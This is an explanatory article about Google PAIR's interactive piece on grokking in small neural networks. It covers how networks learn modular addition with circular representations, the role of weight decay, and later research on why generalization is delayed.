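# "Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?": Google PAIR's interactive article on grokking

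## What the article is and the puzzle it examines

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* is an interactive web article about grokking, a puzzling behavior of some neural networks. The network first gets its training examples right but fails on unseen ones. Then, long after it seems to have finished learning, its accuracy on unseen examples rises abruptly. Six Google researchers, Adam Pearce, Asma Ghandeharioun, Nada Hussein, Nithum Thain, Martin Wattenberg and Lucas Dixon, published the article in August 2023. They trained networks small enough to show all the weights in one picture, worked out how one of them adds numbers, and let readers move back and forth through training with a mouse.

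The article belongs to AI Explorables, a series from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR). Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced the group in *PAIR* as an effort to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems. Dixon and Terry (2023), who by then led PAIR together, describe the Explorables in *Responsible AI at Google Research* as interactive online essays that give a hands-on introduction to key ideas of machine learning. When the series began, Pearce (2020) wrote in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations* that it was meant for people outside the field, for whom papers full of formulas are a barrier. The first two pieces dealt with fairness and bias, and Pearce promised others on interpretability, the question of why a system decided as it did. The grokking article is one such piece, but it is demanding, with matrices in the main text and a trigonometric proof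 in an appendix.

Pearce and colleagues begin by asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a rich grasp of the world or repeat pieces of the enormous body of text they were trained on. Fluent output alone does not settle the question. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), the debate was still active in January 2026. Evidence collected in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, suggests that the answer varies by task, with more generalization in translation and reasoning than in some other uses. Pearce and colleagues concede that it was not yet clear how to apply their kind of analysis to models that large. They instead study a network with a few thousand weights, hoping that the intuitions they form will carry over to larger models. The article does not test whether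 this happens, since every network in it is tiny.

### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, researchers run it on examples whose answers they know, called the training data, and compute the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this thousands of times. Pearce and colleagues use a loss called cross-entropy, which is high when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

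Low loss on the training data proves little, because a network with enough weights can store each answer individually. Researchers therefore hold out a second set of examples, the test data, which they never use to adjust the weights. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* compares overfitting to following only a favorite teacher's advice, which works in that teacher's class but perhaps not in others.

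Of the standard remedies, weight decay and early stopping matter here. Weight decay keeps the weights small during training. In its usual form, training minimizes the loss plus a penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant that the researcher chooses. Squaring makes large weights contribute disproportionately to the penalty. In an example with six weights on Google's course page *Overfitting*, a single weight of 5.0 accounts for about 93% of it. Early stopping is simpler. The researcher tracks the loss on data that the network does not train on and ends training when that loss begins to rise.

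Anyone who follows the rule of early stopping will probably never see a network grok.

### How researchers found grokking

A team at OpenAI was training a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed point as they do on a clock (five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock). According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team member running one of the training sessions forgot to stop it before going on vacation. The network had already overfitted, as expected, but with further training it became accurate on data it had never trained on, and automatic tests alerted the rest of the team. They called this grokking, after the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein's word "grok", which means to understand something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

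Pearce and colleagues date the discovery of grokking to 2021, while most later papers cite 2022. The grokking paper appears in the *Accepted Papers* list of MATH-AI, a workshop at the 2021 ICLR machine-learning conference, and the full version followed in January 2022.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on half of all the equations of the form x / y mod 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training equations came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test equations barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The loss on the test equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, so a researcher using early stopping would have ended training with almost the whole run still ahead.

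The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network was trained on. For one task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was down to 25 or 30% of all equations, removing one further percent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, and there was little or no grokking. The network never generalized on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

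Power and colleagues represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about the numbers' digits or order. Yet when they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the 97 symbols lay in an orderly arrangement around a circle. They did not explain how the network used this arrangement.

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, took up that question using mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's weights and activations (the values its neurons take on a particular input) to try to work out the algorithm it runs. Nanda and Lieberum posted a first account, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022. For the full paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113,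 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model fitted those pairs quickly and generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers worked out from its weights that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

Their best evidence came from altering the trained network, which relied on waves of five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. These results are hard to explain if the waves were only a by-product.

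Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. They found three phases: memorization, then the gradual formation of the general mechanism, then a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps suddenly during the cleanup, when the mechanism already exists. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, grokking is still the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated this kind of tracking.

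By August 2023 the broad explanation of grokking already existed. In *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, their announcement of the article on a forum for AI safety researchers, Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) claim to add pictures of the weights throughout training and an explanation of how a network much simpler than a transformer can do modular addition. They write that they were surprised the explanation of modular addition had taken so long, given how many people had worked on the problem for a year and a half.

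### A network of 24 neurons

The simpler network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in which the inputs feed a single layer of neurons, which feeds the outputs. Pearce and colleagues call it a one-layer MLP because it has one layer of neurons. Other papers call it a two-layer network because they count its two sets of weights.

The task is to compute a + b mod 67. For example, 40 + 50 is 90, and subtracting 67 leaves 23. There are 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible input pairs, which the authors randomly split into training and test data. They chose 67 because a much smaller number would make the task trivial and a much larger one would overload the charts.

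Each input number is encoded in one-hot form, as a list of 67 digits with a 1 in that number's position and 0s everywhere else. Like the arbitrary symbols OpenAI used, this encoding hides the order of the numbers, so 5 is no nearer to 6 than to 60.

The whole network is one line:

scores = ReLU(a × W_input + b × W_input) × W_output

W_input and W_output are tables of weights. Each has a column of 24 weights, one per neuron, for every number from 0 to 66, so together they contain 3,216 weights (2 × 67 × 24). ReLU is the function max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero and leaves other values unchanged.

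A prediction for 40 + 50 goes as follows.

1. Take column 40 and column 50 of W_input. Multiplying by a one-hot list does no more than pick out a column.
2. Add the two columns, neuron by neuron, to get 24 sums.
3. Replace every negative sum with zero.
4. Compare the result with each of the 67 columns of W_output and answer with the number whose column fits best. In a network that has learned the task, this is column 23.

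The last step compares the two lists using a dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is that answer's score, or logit, and another function converts the 67 logits into probabilities. The term "closest" column in the article's main text is slightly imprecise, because a column with larger weights can score higher than one whose direction matches better.

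As a made-up example, suppose a network has three neurons, the column for a is (0.8, −0.2, 0.5), and the column for b is (−1.1, 0.9, 0.4). The columns add up to (−0.3, 0.7, 0.9), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.7, 0.9). An answer with the output column (0.3, 1.0, 0.5) then scores 0 + 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15. The network picks this answer over one with the output column (2.0, −0.4, 0.1), which scores −0.19 because its one large weight is multiplied by 0.

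Both inputs use the same table, so the model always gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. This property of addition is built into the design, and the model has to learn everything else in training.

The authors explain only near the end of the article that the network never generalized when they trained W_input and W_output directly, with or without weight decay. They had to write at least one of these tables as the product of two smaller ones and train those instead. The 3,216 weights on display are the result of multiplying the factors back together. They accurately represent what the network computes, but training did not adjust all of them directly. A reader who stops halfway will not know this, which is a weakness of the presentation.

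### What the reader sees

A line chart at the top of the article shows accuracy over the training run, with one line for the training data and one for the test data. Below it, a heatmap shows all the weights as a grid of colored cells, with a row for each neuron and a column for each number. Moving the pointer along the chart updates the heatmap to show the weights at that point in training. Pearce and colleagues published the code for both the training and the charts. According to the comments under the announcement, the charts are "lots of custom d3" (d3 is a JavaScript library for drawing data).

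Early in the run the grid looks like static, and it still looks noisy while the network answers its training examples correctly and fails on the rest. Stripes appear as the pointer reaches the stretch where test accuracy climbs. By the end, every row swings between high and low values several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66. A second chart draws the rows as curves and groups the neurons that swing equally often. The authors sorted the neurons by their final pattern to make this easier to see. Sorting changes only the order of the rows, so it cannot have produced the waves within them.

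No one built the waves into this network; they appear when it begins to answer unseen sums correctly. Pearce and colleagues treat this timing as a hint that the two are connected. Timing alone can't support a stronger claim. They then ask what rule the weights carry out in the generalizing solution, and why training moves away from the memorizing solution, which already gets the training examples right.

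The researchers judge it too hard to answer both questions at once on the 24-neuron network, so they turn to two simpler models. To study why a network stops relying on memorization during training, they use strings of thirty 1s and 0s, where the answer depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The right method is known in advance, and a network that has learned it must ignore the other 27 digits. To study what the waves compute, they build a five-neuron network for a + b mod 67 that starts with the numbers already arranged on a circle, then look for the same design in the 24-neuron network.

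## How a small network adds numbers on a circle

Pearce and colleagues fix how the five-neuron network represents numbers before training it. Each number i from 0 to 66 becomes the point (cos iω, sin iω), where ω = 2π/67, so the points are evenly spaced around a circle, about 5.4° apart. Training adjusts only the two input weights and two output weights of each neuron, 20 weights in all, and the network still gets every sum right.

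A neuron's two input weights can be drawn as an arrow from the center of the circle. After training, the five input arrows had roughly equal lengths and pointed 72° apart. The output arrows were also evenly spread, but in a different order. From one neuron to the next, the input arrow turns by 72° and the output arrow by 144°. Joining the arrow tips in neuron order therefore gives a pentagon for the inputs and a five-pointed star for the outputs.

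### Why the angle has to double

The network first adds the points for a and b as vectors. Their sum lies on the line through the center at the angle (a + b)ω/2, which is half the angle of the right answer. The sum is long when a and b are close together on the circle and very short when they are almost opposite.

Sums with the same answer can have arrows that point in opposite directions along the same line. In the article's example, 1 + 0 and 2 + 66 both equal 1 mod 67, and both arrows point the same way, at 2.7°. But 34 + 34 also equals 1 mod 67, and its arrow points the opposite way, at 182.7°. Doubling the two angles gives 5.4° and 365.4°, which are the same direction, and the number 1 sits at that angle on the circle.

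A linear network can't do this. Reversing an arrow flips the sign of all its scores, so the answer that scored highest for 1 + 0 would score lowest for 34 + 34. ReLU removes the problem by setting negative values to zero. The table shows the calculations for the three sums, with evenly spaced neurons and all weight arrows of length 1.

| Input direction of neuron | Output direction | Value for 1 + 0 | Value for 2 + 66 | Value for 34 + 34 |
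|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 72° | 144° | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 144° | 288° | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 216° | 72° | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 288° | 216° | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0 |

Each neuron contributes an arrow in its output direction, with a length equal to the neuron's value. For all three sums, these arrows add up to one at 6.0°, even though 34 + 34 activates completely different neurons from the other two. The network outputs 1 because 6.0° is closer to the number 1, at 5.4°, than to the number 2, at 10.7°. The arrow is slightly off 5.4° because of ReLU.

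### The proof for x²

If the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, the construction is exact. Pearce and colleagues prove this in Appendix A for a general modulus M and N evenly spaced neurons. Let ω = 2π/M be the angle between numbers and θ = 2π/N the angle between neurons. Neuron i (counting from 0) has its input arrow at iθ and its output arrow at 2iθ, so the score of a possible answer c is

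score(c) = Σ [cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ)]² · cos(cω − 2iθ)

where the sum runs over all N neurons.

1. The identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2) turns the square bracket into 2 cos((a − b)ω/2) · cos((a + b)ω/2 − iθ). The first factor is the same for every neuron, so it can move outside the sum as 4 cos²((a − b)ω/2).
2. Each neuron is left with a product of the form cos²x · cos y, which equals ¼[2 cos y + cos(2x − y) + cos(2x + y)]. Here x is (a + b)ω/2 − iθ and y is cω − 2iθ.
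3. Written out, the three terms are 2 cos(cω − 2iθ), cos((a + b − c)ω) and cos((a + b + c)ω − 4iθ).
4. In the first and last of these, the angle moves around the circle in equal steps from neuron to neuron, so the cosines add up to zero. The middle term no longer contains i, because doubling the output angle has made the two occurrences of 2iθ cancel. All N neurons contribute the same amount to it.

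The result is

score(c) = N · cos²((a − b)ω/2) · cos((a + b − c)ω)

Only the last factor depends on c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b mod M, so the right answer scores highest.

The proof assumes more than four neurons, but three also work. The unwanted terms turn in steps of 2θ and 4θ, and they cancel unless the number of neurons, N, divides 2 or 4, so only N = 1, 2 or 4 fails.

For an even modulus M, the factor cos²((a − b)ω/2), which Pearce and colleagues treat as positive, is zero whenever a and b are exactly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 3 and 9 cancel, so every answer scores zero. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. When M = 67 and a − b = 33, the factor is about 0.0005. The right answer still scores highest, but by so little that the network can give it only slightly more probability than the others.

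The idea of squaring came from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), which gave weights for a similar network seven months earlier. Each neuron's weights in that network are also cosine waves. The network has separate input tables for a and b, so each neuron has two input waves and one output wave. Each wave has its own phase, which is how far it is shifted sideways. Gromov picks the two input phases at random and sets the output phase to their sum. The term that peaks at a + b then contains no random phase, so it adds up across neurons, while the other terms have random phases and largely average out. When both inputs share one table, as in the article, the two input phases are equal, so the output phase is twice the input phase.

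Random phases cancel only approximately, so Gromov's solution needs many neurons and improves with more. Evenly spaced phases cancel exactly with three or five neurons.

### What ReLU changes

Pearce and colleagues note that the construction is not exact with ReLU, but they do not derive the size of the error. It follows from the Fourier series of ReLU(cos x), which writes the function as a sum of waves:

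ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/π) · [⅓ cos 2x − 1/15 cos 4x + 1/35 cos 6x − 1/63 cos 8x + …]

The useful signal is in the cos 2x term, which doubles the angle. A squared activation is exact because cos²x contains only a constant and a cos 2x term. ReLU produces further terms, and N evenly spaced neurons cancel a cos mx term unless m − 2 or m + 2 is a multiple of N.

For five neurons, that leaves m = 3, 7, 8, 12 and so on. The series has no cos 3x or cos 7x term, so the first unwanted term is cos 8x, which is (1/63)/(1/3) = 1/21 the size of the signal. For six neurons, the first unwanted term is cos 4x, which is (1/15)/(1/3) = 1/5 the size of the signal, so adding a sixth neuron makes the error about four times larger.

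This is because evenly spaced neurons form opposite pairs when their number is even. Apart from the ½ cos x term, which cancels here, ReLU gives the same output for an arrow and its reverse, so the second neuron of each pair adds nothing new. Six neurons therefore measure the sum along only three different lines. Five neurons have no opposite pairs, so they measure it along five lines and are as accurate as ten.

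Five evenly spaced ReLU neurons give a direction that is off by at most 1.5°. With 67 numbers on the circle, the direction can be off by up to 2.7° before a neighboring number is closer. Six neurons give an error of up to 8.8°, and a network with that error would output 7 for 5 + 0. Three neurons, which are enough with an x² activation, fail with ReLU because the ½ cos x term does not cancel and is more than twice as large as the signal.

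### The same stars in the 24-neuron network

Pearce and colleagues look for a circle in the larger network by applying the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) to each neuron's 67 weights, splitting them into waves. A wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls as the input number goes from 0 to 66. The DFT gives a cosine and a sine value for every frequency from 1 to 33. Higher frequencies add no information because, on whole numbers, a wave of frequency 34 looks the same as one of frequency 33.

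By the end of training, each neuron has one dominant frequency, which is 4, 5, 7 or 26 in the run shown. At frequency 4, the numbers still lie on a circle, but counting up by one moves 4 places around it instead of 1. For each group of neurons with the same frequency, the authors plot the cosine and sine values as arrows. The star shapes from the five-neuron network appear again, with output weights turning twice as fast as input weights.

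They also compute each group's separate contribution to the scores, which is close to a wave across the 67 possible answers, with a peak at the right one. The frequency-7 group provides some evidence on timing. After a short plateau at about step 45,000, the loss on the test data falls just as this group's arrows move into a star and its output becomes more like a clean wave. Readers have to judge the match by eye, but can check it in several other training runs, which end up with different frequencies.

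Using several frequencies separates the right answer more clearly from the runner-up. With a single wave, the runner-up scores 99.6% as much as the right answer. The waves of frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 all peak at the right answer but differ elsewhere, so if the four groups contribute equally, the runner-up scores only about 52% as much. The authors call this constructive interference and point out that it lowers the loss without requiring larger weights.

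The other problem is the pairs of numbers that almost cancel, but numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. With ReLU, the factor that depends on a − b is |cos| instead of cos². For numbers 33 apart, this factor is 0.02 at frequency 1, 0.12 at frequency 5 and 0.16 at frequency 7, but 0.82 at frequency 26 and almost 1 at frequency 4.

### Clocks and pizzas

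Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described this kind of solution two months before the article, in transformers trained on addition mod 59. They compare it with the "clock", their name for the addition by rotation that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock adds the angles of a and b directly, which requires multiplying the inputs together, and a transformer's attention mechanism can do this. In the "pizza", the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Each answer has two slices, on opposite sides of the center, and the network needs only an absolute value to treat them as one. The article's network is a pizza, since it adds the two points before doing anything else.

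In the clock algorithm, the right answer's score does not depend on a − b, while in the pizza algorithm it contains the factor |cos((a − b)ω/2)|. Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference in a transformer whose attention they had held constant. When they kept only one circle of its number representation, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so this network also relied on several circles to make up for the low scores of pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them.

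Their results also suggest that the solution may not be general. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network very similar to the article's, with one hidden layer applied to the sum of the two inputs, and found it less clearly pizza-like than versions with an extra layer.

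Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in trained networks. They compared hundreds of networks, including the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of these, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Simple networks that add their inputs, as the article's does, formed it too. If they are right, the article's small network is more representative of transformers than the division into clocks and pizzas implied.

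### How wider ReLU networks compute the sum

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the ReLU layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, without explaining how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain it as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. For a frequency k, measured as an angle per number, they show that

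∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own phase φ. The doubled phase appears here as 2φ, and the article's five-neuron network amounts to the same integral estimated with five rectangles.

Their main example was a transformer with constant attention and 512 neurons. Its neurons' output phases were almost exactly twice their input phases, and the sum differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in 78 of those 100, the phases closely followed the doubling rule at all the main frequencies. The pattern is common, but a substantial minority of networks deviate from it.

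Yip and colleagues also found that most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which the five-neuron model lacks. This wave raises the score of the right answer just when a and b are nearly opposite. With this correction, the overall scores of a pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. This may help explain how networks with the same disc in their first layer could look like two different algorithms when judged by their scores.

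*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of the article's design. The network has the same structure but 512 neurons, and it adds mod 23. For most of the analysis, the researchers train it on the complete table of sums, so there are no unseen examples. Each neuron again settles on one frequency, and the points on a plot of output phase against twice the input phase lie on a straight line. With so many neurons, all 11 possible frequencies appear, and within each frequency the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle.

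He and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4% with x and x³, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This strongly supports the explanation above, because x and x³ change sign when the input does, so they can't bring opposite arrows together. ReLU can, because it equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part cancels across evenly spread neurons.

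They also work out how a network with x² handles nearly opposite pairs when it uses all frequencies equally. Its scores spike at a + b, with two false spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. For 10 + 20 mod 67, the network would score 30 highest, followed by 20 and 40. The false spikes come from the a − b factor, so using every frequency does not entirely remove that factor's effect, but the effect never changes the answer.

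*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) repeats the swap on ReLU networks trained on data with some deliberately wrong answers. Replacing ReLU with x² maintained or improved accuracy on unseen sums, and the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers it had memorized.

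## Why training moves from memorizing to generalizing

The circular algorithm explains how a trained network adds, but not why training produces that algorithm. By the time the waves appear, the network already answers its training examples correctly, so it would seem to have little left to learn. Pearce and colleagues investigate this with the 1s and 0s task, where the network must determine whether the first three of thirty binary digits contain an odd number of 1s.

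### Three digits out of thirty

The network is again a one-layer MLP, and its training set is a fixed batch of 1,200 random sequences. The first three digits have only eight combinations, so each appears about 150 times. The other 27 digits don't affect the answer, but they make almost every sequence unique, so the network can use them to memorize each sequence's answer.

At first the network memorizes the training sequences. Its training accuracy rises while its accuracy on unseen sequences stays close to chance, and the heatmap shows large weights on all 30 digits. With more training, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits shrink almost to zero, and the network gets every unseen sequence right.

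L1 weight decay removes these weights by penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values. The usual L2 form penalizes the sum of their squares, so its pull on a weight weakens as the weight shrinks. L1 decay pulls as hard on a weight of 0.01 as on a weight of 1, so it can bring a useless weight all the way to zero.

Pearce and colleagues also report that L2 decay leaves redundant neurons on this task. A short calculation suggests this happens because splitting a neuron in two doesn't increase the L2 penalty. If a neuron without a bias term is replaced by two copies, each with its input and output weights divided by √2, the copies together produce the same output as the original. The sum of squared weights stays the same, but the sum of absolute values grows by 41%.

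Most of the weights change smoothly from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one, yet accuracy on unseen sequences jumps. According to Pearce and colleagues, the jump comes when weight decay prunes the last weights on the irrelevant digits. A made-up example shows how a steady change can produce a jump. Suppose the three relevant digits always push the score 2 points toward the right answer, while the other 27 together add a uniformly random amount between −R and R. The network answers correctly when the total is positive. As R falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2, accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, 67%, 75% and 100%.

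The training loss rises slightly before the network generalizes. The weights on the irrelevant digits help the network fit its training sequences, so removing them raises this loss. The loss in the article's charts leaves out the weight penalty, but training minimizes the two together, so the charted loss can rise a little when the weights get smaller.

Later work confirms that the training loss can be a poor measure of what a network is learning. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition mod 31 with a method that keeps the size of each update fixed. During one stretch of training, the loss varied by less than 8% in every run while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. In a small transformer, the training loss increased as it generalized.

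### Four outcomes

Grokking needs the right settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the 1s and 0s task, nine for each combination of settings because individual runs vary. They describe four outcomes as weight decay increases:

1. With too little, the network memorizes and never gets past it.
2. With more, it memorizes first and generalizes later, which is grokking.
3. With more still, the training loss and test loss fall together, so there is no delay.
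4. With too much, it learns nothing.

Model size and the amount of training data also matter, and the wrong choice of either can make grokking disappear.

A larger sweep on modular addition suggests that some networks with the first outcome may just not have been trained for long enough. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 networks, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. When weight decay was weak, the time to generalization was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubled the time. Their theory also predicts a range of strong weight decay in which a network fits its training examples but cannot generalize. The article's list has no such range, though the two sweeps used different tasks and losses.

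### The argument from small weights

The article's explanation of grokking amounts to this argument:

1. Training rewards both low loss and small weights.
2. The generalizing solution needs less weight than the memorizing solution to reach the same loss.
3. Once the training loss is low, shrinking the weights gains more than lowering the loss further, so training moves to the generalizing solution.

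Varma and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that weight decay drives grokking by favoring more efficient solutions, according to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025). This explanation became known as the circuit efficiency account. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that models memorize first because there may be many more ways to memorize a training set than to generalize from it, so training is likely to find a memorizing solution sooner. An experiment by Prieto and colleagues supports the broader idea that the delay before generalization depends on how easy memorization is. They replaced the one-hot code for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which made the sums harder to memorize. The delay disappeared, and accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together.

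The argument also has a gap. Training changes weights in small steps, so it can reach a solution with lower total loss only if a gradual path leads there. In the 1s and 0s task, the weights fade smoothly, which shows that such a path exists. On modular addition, the 24-neuron network reached the solution only after the researchers changed how they trained it.

### Which weights have to be small

For that network to generalize, Pearce and colleagues had to factor at least one of its two weight tables:

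W_input = W_embed × W_in-proj

W_output = W_out-proj × W_embedᵀ

Here W_embed holds a representation of each number, and the raised T means that its rows and columns are swapped. Weight decay now acts on the factors. The researchers observe that the generalizing solution uses few frequencies but that the multiplied-out tables have large weights. They conclude that applying weight decay directly to those tables is probably wrong for this task. This complicates the claim that the generalizing solution needs less weight, because whether it does depends on which weights one counts.

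The article does not explain why weight decay works better on the factors, but a likely reason comes from linear algebra. Every table of weights is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). L2 decay on the table itself penalizes the sum of the squared strengths, while L2 decay on two factors penalizes, at best, the plain sum of the strengths. For a table with one pattern of strength 2 and a table with four patterns of strength 1, the sum of squares is 4, but the plain sums are 2 and 4, so decay on the factors favors the table with a single pattern.

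The generalizing solution is of this kind because W_input needs only about 8 of a possible 24 patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of four frequencies. The article's network does not meet all the conditions of the mathematical result, partly because its two tables can share W_embed, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

Wider networks seem to generalize without factoring. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) used weight decay to train unfactored networks of nine widths on addition mod 97. Every run with 192 or more neurons passed 99% accuracy on unseen sums, while networks with 128 or fewer did not reach near-perfect accuracy. The 512-neuron network of He and colleagues was also unfactored. Factoring may therefore make up for a shortage of neurons.

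### Grokking without weight decay

Before the article appeared, Gromov had shown that grokking does not always require weight decay. Gromov trained wider, unfactored networks using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss, without weight decay or any other regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting). The networks grokked, and their weights began to grow just as generalization started. Adding regularization made them grok sooner and with less training data. By contrast, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without regularization.

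The choice of loss may explain much of this difference. Prieto and colleagues point out that with the cross-entropy loss, a network that already answers its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the correct one's logit is higher by 5, doubling both logits widens the gap to 10 and cuts the loss about 150-fold without changing the network's answer. Scaling up can't keep lowering squared error, because squared error penalizes logits that overshoot their targets.

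Scaling eventually stops learning because computers store numbers with limited precision. To turn logits into probabilities, softmax adds up the exponentials of all the logits. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit is about 17 higher than every other logit, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up or down. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

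They tested the explanation by changing how the softmax was computed. With 64-bit arithmetic, collapse came later and accuracy on unseen sums could rise further. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. This let networks without weight decay grok addition mod 113 and a parity task of the same kind as the 1s and 0s task, even though their weights grew substantially. Grokking therefore doesn't require weights to shrink, even on the type of task where the article's argument looks most convincing.

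Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only scales the existing weights. This eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by limiting the scaling, and generalization is delayed until scaling no longer lowers the loss. The account is also incomplete, because networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize with squared error and no regularization, even though squared error removes the benefit of scaling.

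One network in the article, trained without weight decay, began to get unseen sums right and then went back to memorizing, even though its number representations were periodic. Pearce and colleagues conclude that a well-structured representation does not guarantee generalization. They also found a network that generalized, memorized and then generalized again. This network had weight decay, but it was also slightly larger and had more training data, so it is unclear which change brought generalization back.

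*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a similar reversal, called anti-grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples collapses late in training, after the network has grokked. In a multilayer perceptron, adding weight decay made the drop smaller. Weight decay may therefore help a network keep a generalizing solution as well as find one.

### Generalizing while the weights grow

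Even with weight decay, a network can start to generalize without a fall in its total weight. He and colleagues trained their 512-neuron network on 75% of the sums mod 23, with strong weight decay, and found three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorizes and its weights grow rapidly. Accuracy on unseen sums reaches about 70%, but only because the network gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. It fails on every sum if neither order was in the training data. In the second stage, the test loss drops sharply while the weights are still growing. Each neuron's strongest frequency keeps getting stronger, and the others fade. The total weight falls only in the third stage, from about step 10,000, as accuracy slowly rises to 100%.

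He et al. attribute the fading of the weaker frequencies to weight decay. If they are right, weight decay redistributes weight among frequencies well before it reduces the total. The article's account of pruning still holds, but the simple version of the argument, that the network generalizes by moving to smaller weights, does not describe the stage when most of the generalization happens.

Another explanation ties grokking to a shift from "lazy" training, in which the network fits the data while barely changing its features, to "rich" training, in which the features change. Features are the combinations of inputs that the network's neurons respond to. According to Prieto and colleagues, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues made this connection and showed that grokking can happen without regularization in shallow networks with squared error.

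Pracher and colleagues bring weight decay back into this account, but with a different job. They show that weight decay stops a network from fitting its training data exactly. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, as long as the features stay fixed, the share of each component of the target that remains unfitted is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and Λ measures how easily the network can change its output in that direction. If Λ is 98 times λ, 2% remains. If Λ is only twice λ, half remains. The largest errors are therefore in the directions that the current features handle badly, and these errors keep pushing the features to change after every training answer is already right.

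In this theory, weight decay matters because it keeps the training error from reaching zero, whether or not the generalizing solution needs smaller weights. The derivation relies on several approximations once the features start to change. The match between predicted and measured waiting times is also weaker support than it looks, since Pracher and colleagues note that simple linear models with fixed features show the same relation between weight decay and delay.

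### The rule inside networks that fail

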